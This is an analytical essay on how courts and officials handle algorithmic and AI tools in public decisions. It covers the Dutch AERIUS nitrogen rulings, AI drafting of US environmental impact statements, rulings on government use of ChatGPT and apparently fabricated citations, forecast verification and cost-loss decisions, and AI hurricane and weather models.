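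A local group whose volunteers work to keep the bogs wet challenged this permit and five others. It complained that outsiders could hardly find out what the programme assumed. It also pointed out that calculated emissions had fallen between 2000 and 2012, but the ammonia measured in the air had not fallen since 2000.

### Why a public website wasn't enough

In its ruling of 17 May 2017, the court accepted that a six-year programme has to work with assumptions and safety margins, and saw an advantage in assessing all the projects together. But someone who wanted to challenge a permit couldn't check how the authorities had arrived at it. To that person the programme was a "black box", which put the two sides of a lawsuit in unequal positions.

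To correct this, the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme completely, in time, in a suitable form and without waiting for a request. The Raad van State also set a test for whether they had published enough. People must be able to assess the material, or have an expert assess it, and dispute it with reasons. A judge must also be able to decide whether the permit is lawful.

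Anyone could already run AERIUS on a public website, with 190 fact sheets about its methods and data, but people couldn't find out why it contained the numbers it did. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, lists ten of the gaps the court found. The calculations behind the 0.05 mol threshold were missing. The ministers hadn't shown how they arrived at the percentage of farms they expected to close, or how much they expected from voluntary agreements with farmers about animal feed. They also hadn't explained how the forecast dealt with the ammonia measurements the volunteers had raised.

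These gaps matter more than the equations for air currents because each one affects how much room there is for new farms. If fewer farms close than the ministers assumed, the ministers have allocated more room than there is.

The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, examined AERIUS and concluded that it works correctly. The test wasn't independent, because RIVM had taken over management of AERIUS in 2015 and 2016 and compared the software with its other systems. But even a perfect independent test would not have answered the volunteers, because software can calculate correctly from a number that somebody guessed.

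The rule had precedents. In 2015 the same court heard a case about the southern ring road in Groningen, where the noise model used the coordinates of every object in it. The minister thought this was too much data to attach to a report and said the objectors' expert could have made an appointment to see it. The court ruled instead that an authority must attach the data or, if there is too much, publish it digitally and say where. If that is impossible, it must state in the report where people can inspect the data. In 2016 the court applied the same reasoning to another noise study. In both cases the authority lost because nobody could check or reproduce its study from what it had published.

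Publishing the inputs may still not be enough. Benhadi describes a 2014 case in which somebody entered a peak-noise correction that the rules didn't allow. The program ignored the correction, so it didn't affect the result. A reader who saw only the inputs would have thought the result was wrong, so people also need to know what a program does with its inputs.

This standard suits a model with a list of inputs and a set of equations, but it is harder to apply to an AI model that has learned from examples. A ministry could publish the millions of numbers inside such a model without helping a farmer or a bog volunteer dispute a result. The court asked for whatever an opponent needs to argue back. For a learned model, that would probably include the training data, the error rates in places like the one at issue, and a way to run the model with different inputs.

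### How the programme fell

The 2017 ruling left open the main question of whether EU law allowed such a programme at all. The Dutch judges were inclined to think it did. They thought an assessment could count the benefits of measures that hadn't yet taken effect, if the measures were certain to happen and to work. They asked the EU's Court of Justice, which answered in November 2018 that an authority may count expected benefits only if those benefits are certain at the time of the assessment.

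The PAS could not meet that condition. On 29 May 2019 the Council of State ruled that the PAS could not be the basis for permits, because it had allocated room for nitrogen deposition based on future improvements that were not certain enough. The ministers would still have lost if they had published every assumption in AERIUS. Dutch authorities kept using AERIUS to calculate deposition because the court had rejected the reliance on future improvements, not the software.

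By the end of 2016, people had submitted 3,103 notifications and 4,299 permit applications under the programme. When thousands of decisions rely on one assessment, a single mistake can cause them all to fail, whereas a mistake in a separate assessment of one farm affects only that farm.

### Environmental statements in the United States

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects before they decide. For projects with significant effects, an agency must write an environmental impact statement explaining why it wants the project, comparing alternatives (including doing nothing), and describing the area as it is now and how the project would affect it.

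NEPA is less strict than the Dutch rule about protected areas because it lets an agency approve a project that will do great damage, as long as the agency has considered the damage first. The law therefore relies entirely on agencies thinking about what is in the environmental impact statement, so it matters who or what writes it.

PermitAI is a set of AI tools for environmental reviews from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). It began as a pilot to bring together the records of past reviews, because separate agencies held most of them and outsiders could hardly search them. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) reports that the resulting collection, NEPATEC, holds more than 140,000 documents and decisions from over fifty years. Federal reviewers can search it in plain language with SearchNEPA.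 For example, staff at an agency planning a dam can look up what earlier impact statements predicted for similar rivers.

PNNL also wants to build search tools for the public and for companies. A residents' group that could find every earlier statement about a pipeline crossing a wetland would have much better arguments. So far, PNNL has mainly built tools for the agencies.

### 102 drafting tasks

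PNNL and OpenAI tested whether AI could write parts of an impact statement. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues) describes the test, which has 102 tasks drawn from 22 published statements and 19 agencies, one of them a Hawaii state department. Nineteen experts with experience of such statements wrote the tasks. For each task, an expert listed what the section should cover, supplied the source documents (six on average) and wrote a marking scheme.

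The test used three coding agents, which companies built for programmers, but the language models inside them can also search the web, write reports and revise their own work. For comparison, the researchers tested the same models in a simpler setup, where software selected relevant passages and the model wrote from them. Three language models then scored every draft from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the section the agency had published. A 3 meant partly correct, and a 5 meant correct and complete.

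| System | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall | Experts' overall mark (25 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 | 3.43 |
| GPT-5, simpler arrangement | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 | – |

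The agents averaged about 8 to 14 minutes per draft and easily beat the simpler arrangement. OpenAI's product didn't win even though OpenAI helped write the paper, which makes the ranking more believable. The agents ran on models from 2025, so agents running on newer models would probably do better.

Every system scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. In the simpler arrangement, GPT-5 scored 4.11 for clarity and 1.90 for accuracy, so its drafts were easy to read but mostly wrong or incomplete. An official or resident who judged a statement by how well it reads would be badly misled.

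The experts' marks overstate how well the agents usually do, because for each task the experts saw only the draft that language models had picked as the best of each agent's five. The models could compare the drafts with the published section. An agency writing a new statement has no published section, so it can't choose its best draft that way. The experts also ranked Gemini CLI above Codex CLI, while the models ranked them the other way round, and the models' marks differed from the experts' by 0.5 to 0.9 points on average. The test can therefore show that agents beat the simpler arrangement, but it is less reliable for small differences between agents.

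### What a drafting score leaves out

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their marks don't fully capture whether a draft would stand up in court. One reason is that the experts had already decided which documents mattered and what the section had to discuss. In a real review, the worst failures can happen in making those decisions. For example, if nobody asks whether a road will cut deer off from water, a draft can cover every topic on its list and still omit that effect.

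A high score also can't show that the agency considered the effects. NEPA is meant to ensure that officials learn about the damage while they can still change the plan. Suppose a regional director decides in March to build a dam, and in April an agent produces a flawless section on fish. The section is accurate, but it played no part in the decision. The same could happen with a statement written by people, but until now writing one has taken so much work that several employees had to study the project. Some of them would notice that the fish survey had skipped the spawning season. Someone who only checks a fluent draft is less likely to notice, given how weak human review can be.

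The test also doesn't measure whether the public was heard. Its tasks came from the sections on purpose, alternatives, existing conditions, consequences and ways to reduce harm, not from replies to public comments. A language model could write replies to 10,000 letters, but the agency would still have to show that somebody with the power to change the project had considered what the letters said.

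### The dispute over speed

Agencies have good reason to want faster reviews. A power line can't deliver wind power while it waits three years for approval, and people who need a bridge have to do without it. In Caputo's example, the government spent three years changing one number, the limit for fine-particle air pollution. It had to process 700,000 comments and published 200 pages of explanation. PNNL says its tools can reduce delays and costs and free experts for harder analysis.

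The savings so far look modest. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and PNNL test AI agents on NEPA drafting work*, OpenAI said the experts thought agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or roughly 15% of drafting time. This is an estimate, not a measurement. If a review took two years and drafting took up a third of that, a 15% saving would shorten it by about five weeks. Field surveys, disagreements between agencies and lawsuits would take as long as before.

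Critics worry about what else agencies will cut. In *Interior's New Strategic Plan*, Whitehouse and Rosenthal (2026) criticise the Interior Department's plan for 2026 to 2030, which promises to "streamline environmental reviews". They say it offers the public no clear way to comment meaningfully on major decisions, and that it would "consolidate" the department's staff and add people only in law enforcement. They write for Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a campaign group that defends such employees, so their opposition to job cuts is to be expected. Their complaint about AI concerns data centres on public land, not statements written by machine.

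The critics' two main objections still apply to machine drafting. A department can't use the hours it saves for careful checking if it has lost the staff who could do it. If it also gives the public less opportunity to comment, it loses outsiders who might have caught mistakes. Using AI doesn't have to cause either problem. An agency could use the five weeks to extend the comment period, and the critics would then have much less to object to.

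Ziaja (2023) argues in *How Algorithm-Assisted Decisionmaking is Influencing Environmental Law and Climate Adaptation* that disputes over the value judgements in agencies' algorithms take place under rules that exclude people unless somebody deliberately prevents it. The bog volunteers had this problem with AERIUS and needed a court to solve it.

### Reasons given at the time

American law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, though it has no general rule like the Dutch one about publishing assumptions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can overturn a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary. To avoid that, the agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Courts judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made it, not by reasons its lawyers offer later.

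If a model predicts that a dam will kill 40% of the trout in a river, an agency that cites the figure should also explain why it trusts the model for this river, how far off the figure could be, and why it considers the loss acceptable. The model can help answer the first two questions, but the agency must give its own reasons for accepting the loss.

The rule against later reasons is especially useful with language models, which can produce a plausible justification for almost anything within seconds. If an official approves the dam first and then asks a chatbot to explain why, the explanation may be excellent, but it isn't the reason she approved the dam. A court would have trouble discovering that the explanation came later unless the agency had kept dated records.

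### Seven County

Courts examine these reasons less closely the more they defer to the agency. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially in NEPA cases. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court found that the board's impact statement, which was more than 3,600 pages long, gave too little attention to the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that an agency may decide how much detail to include and which effects to study, as long as its choices are reasonable and it explains them. It added that a flaw in the statement doesn't always require a court to overturn the approval.

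Caputo reads the case as part of an effort to make government simpler. A year earlier the Court had stopped deferring to agencies about what laws mean, but in this case it kept deferring because deference reduces the burden of environmental procedure.

The case was not about AI, but it could help or hurt an agency that uses AI to draft. It could help because a judge who leaves the amount of detail to the agency is less likely to find the weak spots in an AI draft. But the Court told judges to defer because these choices call for expertise and judgement that agencies have and courts lack, and that reason seems not to apply if nobody at the agency exercised any judgement.

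### Attribution and reliability

That second point is the subject of a legal article on attribution, the question of whether an analysis counts in law as the public authority's own. According to *Who Speaks for the Algorithm?*, a summary of the article by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, a court should ask whether an analysis belongs to the agency before asking whether it is reliable, meaning whether its data and methods are sound.

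An analysis can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose an agency's hydrologist spends a month on a flood study but uses data from a faulty gauge. The study is the agency's own work, but its results are wrong. Now suppose a contractor's AI model predicts a pipeline's greenhouse gas emissions very accurately, but nobody at the agency knows what figure it uses for methane leaks. The prediction is reliable, but the agency can't say it reached that prediction through its own reasoning.

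The article proposes three conditions for attribution. The agency must control the analysis and formally adopt it. It must know where the data came from, whether the model suits the place, and how uncertain the result is. The public must be able to see where the agency used AI, and the agency must answer comments about that use. In the pipeline example, the agency would appoint a team to review the model, let named employees adjust the methane figure, and tell the public about the model at the start of the review.

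These steps are sensible, but it is less clear that courts need a separate test. Contractors have written impact statements under agencies' direction for decades, and an agency that signs one is responsible for its contents. If the agency doesn't understand the methane figure, it will fail to explain it and can lose in court for that reason under existing rules. The second condition also looks a lot like reliability, which blurs the article's distinction.

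Attribution is most useful where a result is right but nobody can say why the agency chose it. It may also become more useful as more people take part in writing. Acharya and colleagues note that many agencies have, or are setting up, procedures for reviewing statements prepared by the company behind a project. A mining company could then use AI to write the statement about its own mine, and the agency could use AI to review it, in which case the agency might contribute only its signature.

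### Two rulings from outside environmental law

Two 2026 rulings by American trial courts deal with officials who relied on AI, or seem to have done so. Neither is an environmental case, and trial court rulings don't bind other judges.

The first is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, pasted descriptions of hundreds of research and culture grants into ChatGPT. They asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a documentary about a massacre because it dealt with black civil rights, and a study of the plastics industry with no explanation beyond "#DEI". DOGE adopted the answers wholesale and cancelled more than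 1,400 grants.

In May 2026 the court found this unconstitutional because the government had punished ideas it disliked and had singled out grants for mentioning a race or another protected group. The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided context. The court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the standard and then used ChatGPT's reasons as its own, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

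An environmental agency also chooses its model, decides what to ask it and adopts the answer, so by the same logic it couldn't blame the model for a bad result. But this ruling and the attribution article seem to conflict. The court held that the answers were the government's own even though DOGE hardly reviewed them. Under the article's test, an agency couldn't call an analysis its own after so little review.

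The two are consistent if the test for blaming an agency for a machine's result differs from the test for giving it credit. An agency that uses a machine should answer for any resulting harm, however carelessly it used the machine, because otherwise carelessness would be a defence. But an agency that asks a judge to trust its expertise is asking for a benefit, so it is fair to make it show that it used that expertise. The ruling about the grants covers only blame, so a court would still have to decide whether the same agency deserves credit.

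The second ruling, *Hennepin County v. HHS*, concerns the Department of Health and Human Services, which in June 2026 told organisations with grants to prevent teenage pregnancy that they must teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the department supported the idea with seven footnotes. A lawyer for the other side checked them and swore that two of the articles seemed to be invented. Three other footnotes cited journals that had never published the articles listed, and the real articles she found by the same authors didn't support the department's claims.

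In a 19 August opinion, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that some of the studies appeared "either not to exist or not to support" the claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He didn't find that AI had written the citations, and he didn't need to, because a false citation is no better if a person made it up. The case was still open at the start of September.

Cooper accepted that the department may hold its own views on how to prevent teenage pregnancy, but under the Administrative Procedure Act it can't impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the money for copying programmes with proven results. The department had admitted that standards for teaching body literacy barely existed, and its footnotes didn't contain the evidence it needed.

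This ruling applies to environmental decisions more directly than the first, because people challenge impact statements under the same Act. The same failure could plausibly occur in those statements. The experts who marked the PNNL drafts repeatedly found problems with citations, and the best agent scored only 3.64 out of 5 for its references. An employee can check a footnote in a few minutes, so an agency has little excuse for a false one. Noticing that a draft omits an important study is much harder.

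### What to keep on file

By April 2026, federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, and they classed 445 of these as high-impact. Caputo wants the official record of a decision to include a file on every AI system behind it. The file would say what the system is for, how the agency tested and monitored it, and which version it used. Judges would then defer to an agency because it had audited its AI properly, and not simply because it is supposed to be expert. (This is separate from the impact assessments that some governments require before an agency uses a system at all.)

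Caputo complains that procedures have piled up until nobody can follow them, but his file adds another. He answers that an agency can reuse one audit for many decisions. That works for general questions, such as how often a drafting tool invents sources. It works less well for questions such as whether a river model suits a particular river, because somebody has to check that each time.

When a decision rests on a language model's answer, the file would have to include the exact instructions, the documents the model received, its unedited answer and any changes people made to it. The same question can produce a different answer the next day, and the developer may withdraw the model. Without these records, nobody could repeat the analysis in the way the Dutch court required for noise studies.

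Caputo would also require an agency to go through a new procedure when an update to its AI changes the rule the system applies. An agency might publish a draft statement in spring, invite comments, and find in summer that the developer has replaced the model. If the new model predicts twice as much damage to the river, or half as much, the public has commented on an analysis the agency no longer uses. The agency should then publish the new figures and invite comments again, even if this takes up the five weeks that AI had saved.

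## How can officials tell whether a prediction is good enough to act on?

To decide whether to act on a prediction, officials need to know how good the model's past forecasts have been and what the consequences of each kind of mistake would be. They need this even if the model is flawlessly documented. Suppose a flood model gives a town an 8% chance of flooding. If officials wait until they are certain, residents may have no time to leave, but if they evacuate the town whenever a flood is possible, they will waste a lot of money and people will stop listening to warnings.

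### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hypothetical town has a record of 2,000 daily forecasts from its flood program. Each evening the program gave one of three probabilities that the river would flood the next day.

| Forecast chance of a flood | Days with this forecast | Days when it flooded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,880 | 2 |
| 8% | 100 | 8 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |

These forecasts are well calibrated, because floods followed the 8% forecasts 8% of the time and the 50% forecasts half the time. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast good enough to act on. The river flooded on 20 of the 2,000 days, so a program that gave a 1% chance every evening would also be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to decide when to leave.

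The town has to choose a cut-off to turn probabilities into warnings. If it warns people only when the chance of a flood is 50%, it issues 20 warnings, and floods follow 10 of them. The hit rate, the share of floods that had a warning, is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings with no flood, is also 50%. If the town also warns when the chance is 8%, it issues 120 warnings and catches 18 floods, so the hit rate rises to 90% and the false alarm ratio to 85%. Because the same program can produce either result, a supplier who advertises a high hit rate should have to give the false alarm ratio too.

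Overall accuracy, the share of days on which the town was right to warn or not to warn, is a poor way to judge predictions of rare disasters. It is 99% with the higher cut-off and about 95% with the lower one. But a town that never warned, and so missed every flood, would also be right on 99% of days.

The US National Hurricane Center uses a better measure, the critical success index, for storms that strengthen suddenly. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the index divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, which leaves out quiet days. The town scores 33% with the higher cut-off and 15% with the lower one. But a false alarm lowers the score as much as a miss does, and most people who have been flooded without warning would consider a miss worse.

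A forecast's lead time is how long before the event it arrives. A town that needs twelve hours to evacuate can't do so in time if a flood forecast arrives three hours ahead, even if the forecast is perfect. Forecasts also become less accurate as lead time grows. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 37 km twelve hours ahead and 300 km five days ahead. Officials therefore need to know the lead time to judge a claim about accuracy.

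### The cost-loss rule

Call the cost of a protective action C, the loss it would prevent L, and the probability of the disaster p. If officials act, they pay C whatever happens. If they don't, they lose L with probability p, which comes to p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average if

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

C / L is the cost-loss ratio, and under this rule it is the threshold that the probability has to exceed.

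Suppose evacuating the town costs $2 million and prevents a loss of $40 million if the flood comes. The threshold for evacuating is 2 / 40, or 5%, so a forecast with an 8% chance of flooding justifies leaving. Over 100 such forecasts, evacuating every time would cost $200 million, while the eight expected floods would cost $320 million if people stayed. Evacuating would therefore save $120 million, even though 92 of the 100 alarms would be false.

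The forecaster has made no mistake in those 92 cases, but residents may not see it that way, and some will ignore the next order. If the town values the lost trust at $3 million and adds it to the cost of evacuating, the threshold rises to 5 / 40, or 12.5%, and people should stay at home. (Strictly, an evacuation costs trust only if the alarm is false, which gives a threshold of 11.6%, but 8% falls short either way.)

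Nobody can measure the cost of lost trust to the nearest million dollars, but it is easier to work out how high that cost would have to be to reverse the decision. With a forecast of 8%, it would have to be about $1.3 million per false alarm, so officials only need to judge whether the actual cost is higher or lower.

The rule compares averages, so it suits a national agency that deals with many floods better than a town that a single $40 million loss would bankrupt. Such a town has reason to act at a lower probability. The rule also assumes that the forecast probability is correct. In the town's records, floods followed 8 of the 100 forecasts that gave an 8% chance, but that result is plausible for any true chance from about 3.5% to 15%, a range that includes the 5% threshold.

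Officials can often wait for a better forecast, an option the simple rule leaves out. Suppose the flood is two days away, and tomorrow's forecast will change its probability from 8% to either 40% (one time in five) or zero. If evacuating tomorrow would still prevent $30 million of the $40 million loss, waiting costs $1.2 million on average, compared with $2 million for evacuating now. If the roads are already filling with water and evacuating tomorrow would prevent only $10 million of the loss, waiting costs $2.8 million on average, and the town should evacuate now.

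### Whose costs and whose losses?

Setting C and L involves political judgements, as setting an objective function does. Suppose a second district has as many residents as the first and the same chance of a flood, but its homes are worth half as much, so an evacuation there prevents a loss of $20 million. Its threshold is 10%. If the forecast were 8%, officials would evacuate the richer district but not the poorer one. A council that finds this unacceptable has to count something besides property.

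The cost of evacuating is just as debatable. A county's budget covers buses and shelters but not the wages that cleaners lose when their workplaces close, or the harm that a night-time move does to frail patients. If the county leaves these out, its estimate of C will be too low and it will evacuate too readily. The people who bear the cost may also be different from those who avoid the loss. Shopkeepers on a hill lose a day's trade for the sake of families in basement flats. That may well be right, but the ratio doesn't show that anybody made that choice.

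People also have different thresholds for the same flood. A farmer who can move a $100,000 herd uphill for $500 should do so whenever the chance of losing it to the flood is above 0.5%. He can't apply that threshold if the agency publishes only a yes-or-no warning based on its own ratio, so there is a good case for publishing the probability as well. The council could set the town's ratio in a calm year, and officials could then apply it themselves or use it to trigger a pre-authorised action.

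### What a forecast is worth

A score called relative value measures how much a forecast helps somebody with a particular cost-loss ratio. It compares the cost of following the forecast with the cost of knowing only the long-run average, and with the cost of knowing the future perfectly:

relative value = (cost with averages − cost with the forecast) / (cost with averages − cost with perfect knowledge)

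A perfect forecast scores 100%, one that helps no more than the average scores zero, and one that makes things worse scores below zero.

Officials in the invented town know that the river floods on 1% of days. This is below their 5% threshold for evacuating, so without forecasts they would never evacuate, and the 20 floods would cost $800 million. With perfect knowledge they would evacuate 20 times, for $40 million. If they evacuate whenever the forecast chance of a flood is 8% or more, they spend $240 million on 120 evacuations and lose $80 million to the two floods they miss. The relative value of the forecasts is then (800 − 320) / (800 − 40), or 63%. Raising the cut-off to 50% would reduce it to 47%. But if each false alarm also costs $3 million in lost trust, the higher cut-off does better, at 43% compared with 23%.

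Google DeepMind used this score to compare WeatherNext Cyclones, its AI model for hurricanes and typhoons, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many European governments fund. An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts for the same period, and the share of them that contain an event gives its probability. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that their model's forecasts of hurricane-force winds had a higher relative value than ECMWF's at every cost-loss ratio.

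The size of the ensemble matters most to people who should act at low probabilities. An ensemble of 50 forecasts can't show a probability between zero and 2%, so it is too coarse for somebody who should act at 0.1%. The AI model is fast enough for the team to make 1,000 forecasts at a time. For a cost-loss ratio of 0.1%, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were worth more than 50 made five days ahead.

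### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

A live season is a stricter test than old storms, because nobody can adjust a model to fit storms that haven't happened yet. The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time work in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues then compared the forecasts with where the storms had gone and how strong they had been. These are the average errors in the Atlantic:

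| Forecast | Position, 1 day ahead | Position, 3 days ahead | Position, 5 days ahead | Wind speed, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Center's official forecast | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 27 km/h |
| Google DeepMind | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 27 km/h |
| ECMWF's physical model | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 55 km/h |
| US global physical model (GFS) | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 48 km/h |

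Google's model predicted storms' locations more accurately than the official forecast up to three days ahead, and about as accurately after that. The official forecasters could use Google's model, so their forecast wasn't purely human. The physical models in the table cover the whole globe and predict wind speeds poorly. The best specialised hurricane model missed the wind speed by 30 km/h three days ahead, much closer to Google's result than the global models were.

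The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts of a handful of storms, and the ranking varies. In the eastern Pacific, Google's average five-day error was 162 km, compared with 207 km for the official forecast and 252 km for ECMWF. Alet and colleagues found a similarly large advantage worldwide in 2023 and 2024, with a five-day error of 230 km for their model and 370 km for the average of ECMWF's ensemble. That gives about 30 hours' more notice at the same accuracy. In the 2025 Atlantic season, that five-day advantage almost disappeared. Cangialosi and Martinez also helped write Google's paper, so the two sources aren't independent, although the Hurricane Center applies the same procedure to every model.

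A season's forecast errors also depend on how difficult its storms were to predict. Official Atlantic forecasts of wind speed three days ahead were wrong by an average of 29 km/h in 2025, up from 20 km/h over the previous five years. The error of a simple statistical formula that the Center uses as a baseline also rose, from 36 to 59 km/h, which suggests that the 2025 storms were harder to predict. The Center defines skill as the percentage by which a forecast improves on this baseline, and its skill rose from 43% to 50%. Officials who looked only at the raw errors would have missed this improvement.

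Both human forecasters and AI accurately predicted the track of Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm that struck Jamaica in October 2025. According to slides by the National Hurricane Center, the center's forecast four days before landfall was only 20 km out, and Google's model matched or slightly beat the official track forecasts. Sudden strengthening remains harder to predict. Google's model raised the critical success index for it from just under 0.3 to 0.5, according to its developers, but an index of 0.5 still means that misses and false alarms combined are as common as hits.

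Only preliminary figures are available for 2026, covering the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), an article by the Florida television station Local 10, reports that Google's model did about as well as the official forecasts of wind speed. A consensus forecast called HCCA, which combines several models and corrects for their past errors, did better than either. The 2026 figures don't include ECMWF's AI model, which showed promise in 2025.

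Combining models works because their errors differ. Alet and colleagues estimate that adding their model to one of the Hurricane Center's usual combinations would have made its track forecasts 28% more accurate on average, but its wind speed forecasts only 6% more accurate.

An official should also check which part of a forecast has improved. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, a general weather model from Google, on tropical cyclones around the world. It forecast storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds, and its ensemble had calibration errors. The coarse global data used to train such models blur the peak of a storm, so the hurricane version was also trained on records of past cyclones. The study scored locations only in forecasts that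 contained the storm, and it didn't count predicted storms that never formed, so it can't give a false alarm ratio.

### Records and gray swans

A model that forecasts well on average can still fail on the events that matter most. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading AI models on weather that broke local records set between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of their training data. Most of the AI models beat ECMWF's physical model at forecasting temperatures overall, but the physical model beat all of them on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time.

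The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold. The further a temperature went beyond the old record, the larger the error, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the highest value in the training data. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement between them adds little confidence in a forecast.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, a preprint from October, argue that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in it give a single forecast and were trained to minimize the average squared error, which is lowest when a model forecasts the mean of all possible outcomes. If there is an 80% chance of 35°C and a 20% chance of 45°C, the model will forecast the mean, 37°C, which leaves out the possible record of 45°C. ECMWF's single forecast is one possible course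 of the weather, so it may include the 45°C.

Wessel and his colleagues compared ECMWF's ensemble with the one from Google's AI model, WeatherNext 2, using record heat on land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The AI model was also well calibrated, whereas records happened about one and a half times as often as ECMWF's ensemble implied. A simple statistical correction to ECMWF's forecasts reduced the missed records to about Google's level, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records and still scored worse overall than Google's.

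These results depend on the data used to check the forecasts. The main test used ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather, which combines observations with a model. A second, widely used reconstruction contained a different set of records. About half of them also appeared in the first set, but only 40% of the first set appeared in the second. On the second set, the AI models sometimes did worse than ECMWF's. When checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better than ECMWF's, but by a smaller margin than in the main test. About half of the station records were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's. The station figures are the most relevant to a city deciding when to open cooling centres, and they are poor for every model.

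The two studies are compatible. One found that single AI forecasts understate records, and the other found that at least some newer AI ensembles handled record heat better than ECMWF's did in 2022. Zhang and his colleagues expected the newer models to have the same weakness because they learn from the same history. That expectation now looks too pessimistic for heat. But Wessel's team tested one variable in one year, and the records in their test include unusually mild winter nights as well as deadly heatwaves. Their results do not show whether AI can forecast cyclones or rainfall beyond anything in the historical record.

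*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* defines a gray swan as an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that it doesn't appear in the available records. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of such tropical cyclones by Sun and colleagues, which found that the AI model FourCastNet forecast cyclones substantially better when its training data included extreme ones. Its forecasts may therefore be less reliable for a coast facing a storm stronger than any on record. However, another AI model, GraphCast, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar weather in other regions.

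An event can also be unusual without being strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks better than physical models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Port officials who relied on the average error would not discover this weakness until a typhoon turned towards their port.

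Like SAPEA, Zhang and his colleagues recommend running physical and AI models side by side. This helps most when the two disagree. Suppose the town's AI model gives a 2% chance of a record flood and the physical model gives 12%, with the 5% threshold between them. In ordinary weather, officials could trust whichever model has the better record, but neither has a record for a flood that nobody has seen. If they evacuate, they are choosing to risk an unnecessary evacuation rather than rely on the AI model outside the conditions it learned from. That choice is defensible, but officials can't justify it by verification scores alone.

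### Doing nothing in Brisbane

Officials may also have to justify a decision not to act on a forecast. In January 2011, floods in Brisbane, Australia, reached a suburban store belonging to Rodriguez & Sons. The company led a class action over how engineers had operated the dams upriver. A central complaint was that the engineers had released too little water early on, when forecasts predicted more heavy rain.

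An early release makes room behind a dam but can flood people downstream, needlessly if the rain doesn't come. Holding the water back avoids that damage but leaves less room for a larger flood. The cost-loss rule also applies to this choice. If an early release would do $10 million of damage and prevent $200 million in a severe flood, it is justified when the chance of that flood is above 5%. An engineer who thinks the chance is 20% can't justify waiting merely by saying that the forecast is uncertain.

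The Supreme Court of New South Wales decided *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019) after hearings that ran, with breaks, from December 2017 to March 2019. The judge found Seqwater (the public water authority), SunWater (another water company) and the state of Queensland liable for negligence, according to the court's *Judgment Summary* (2019). A later judgment assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the state, according to the Australian Water Association's *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*.

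SunWater and the state settled, but Seqwater appealed. In September 2021, three judges of the New South Wales Court of Appeal allowed the appeal in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021). The law firm Maurice Blackburn notes that Seqwater had dropped its challenge to the findings about its duty of care shortly before the hearing, so the outcome did not depend on whether Seqwater owed people downstream a duty of care.

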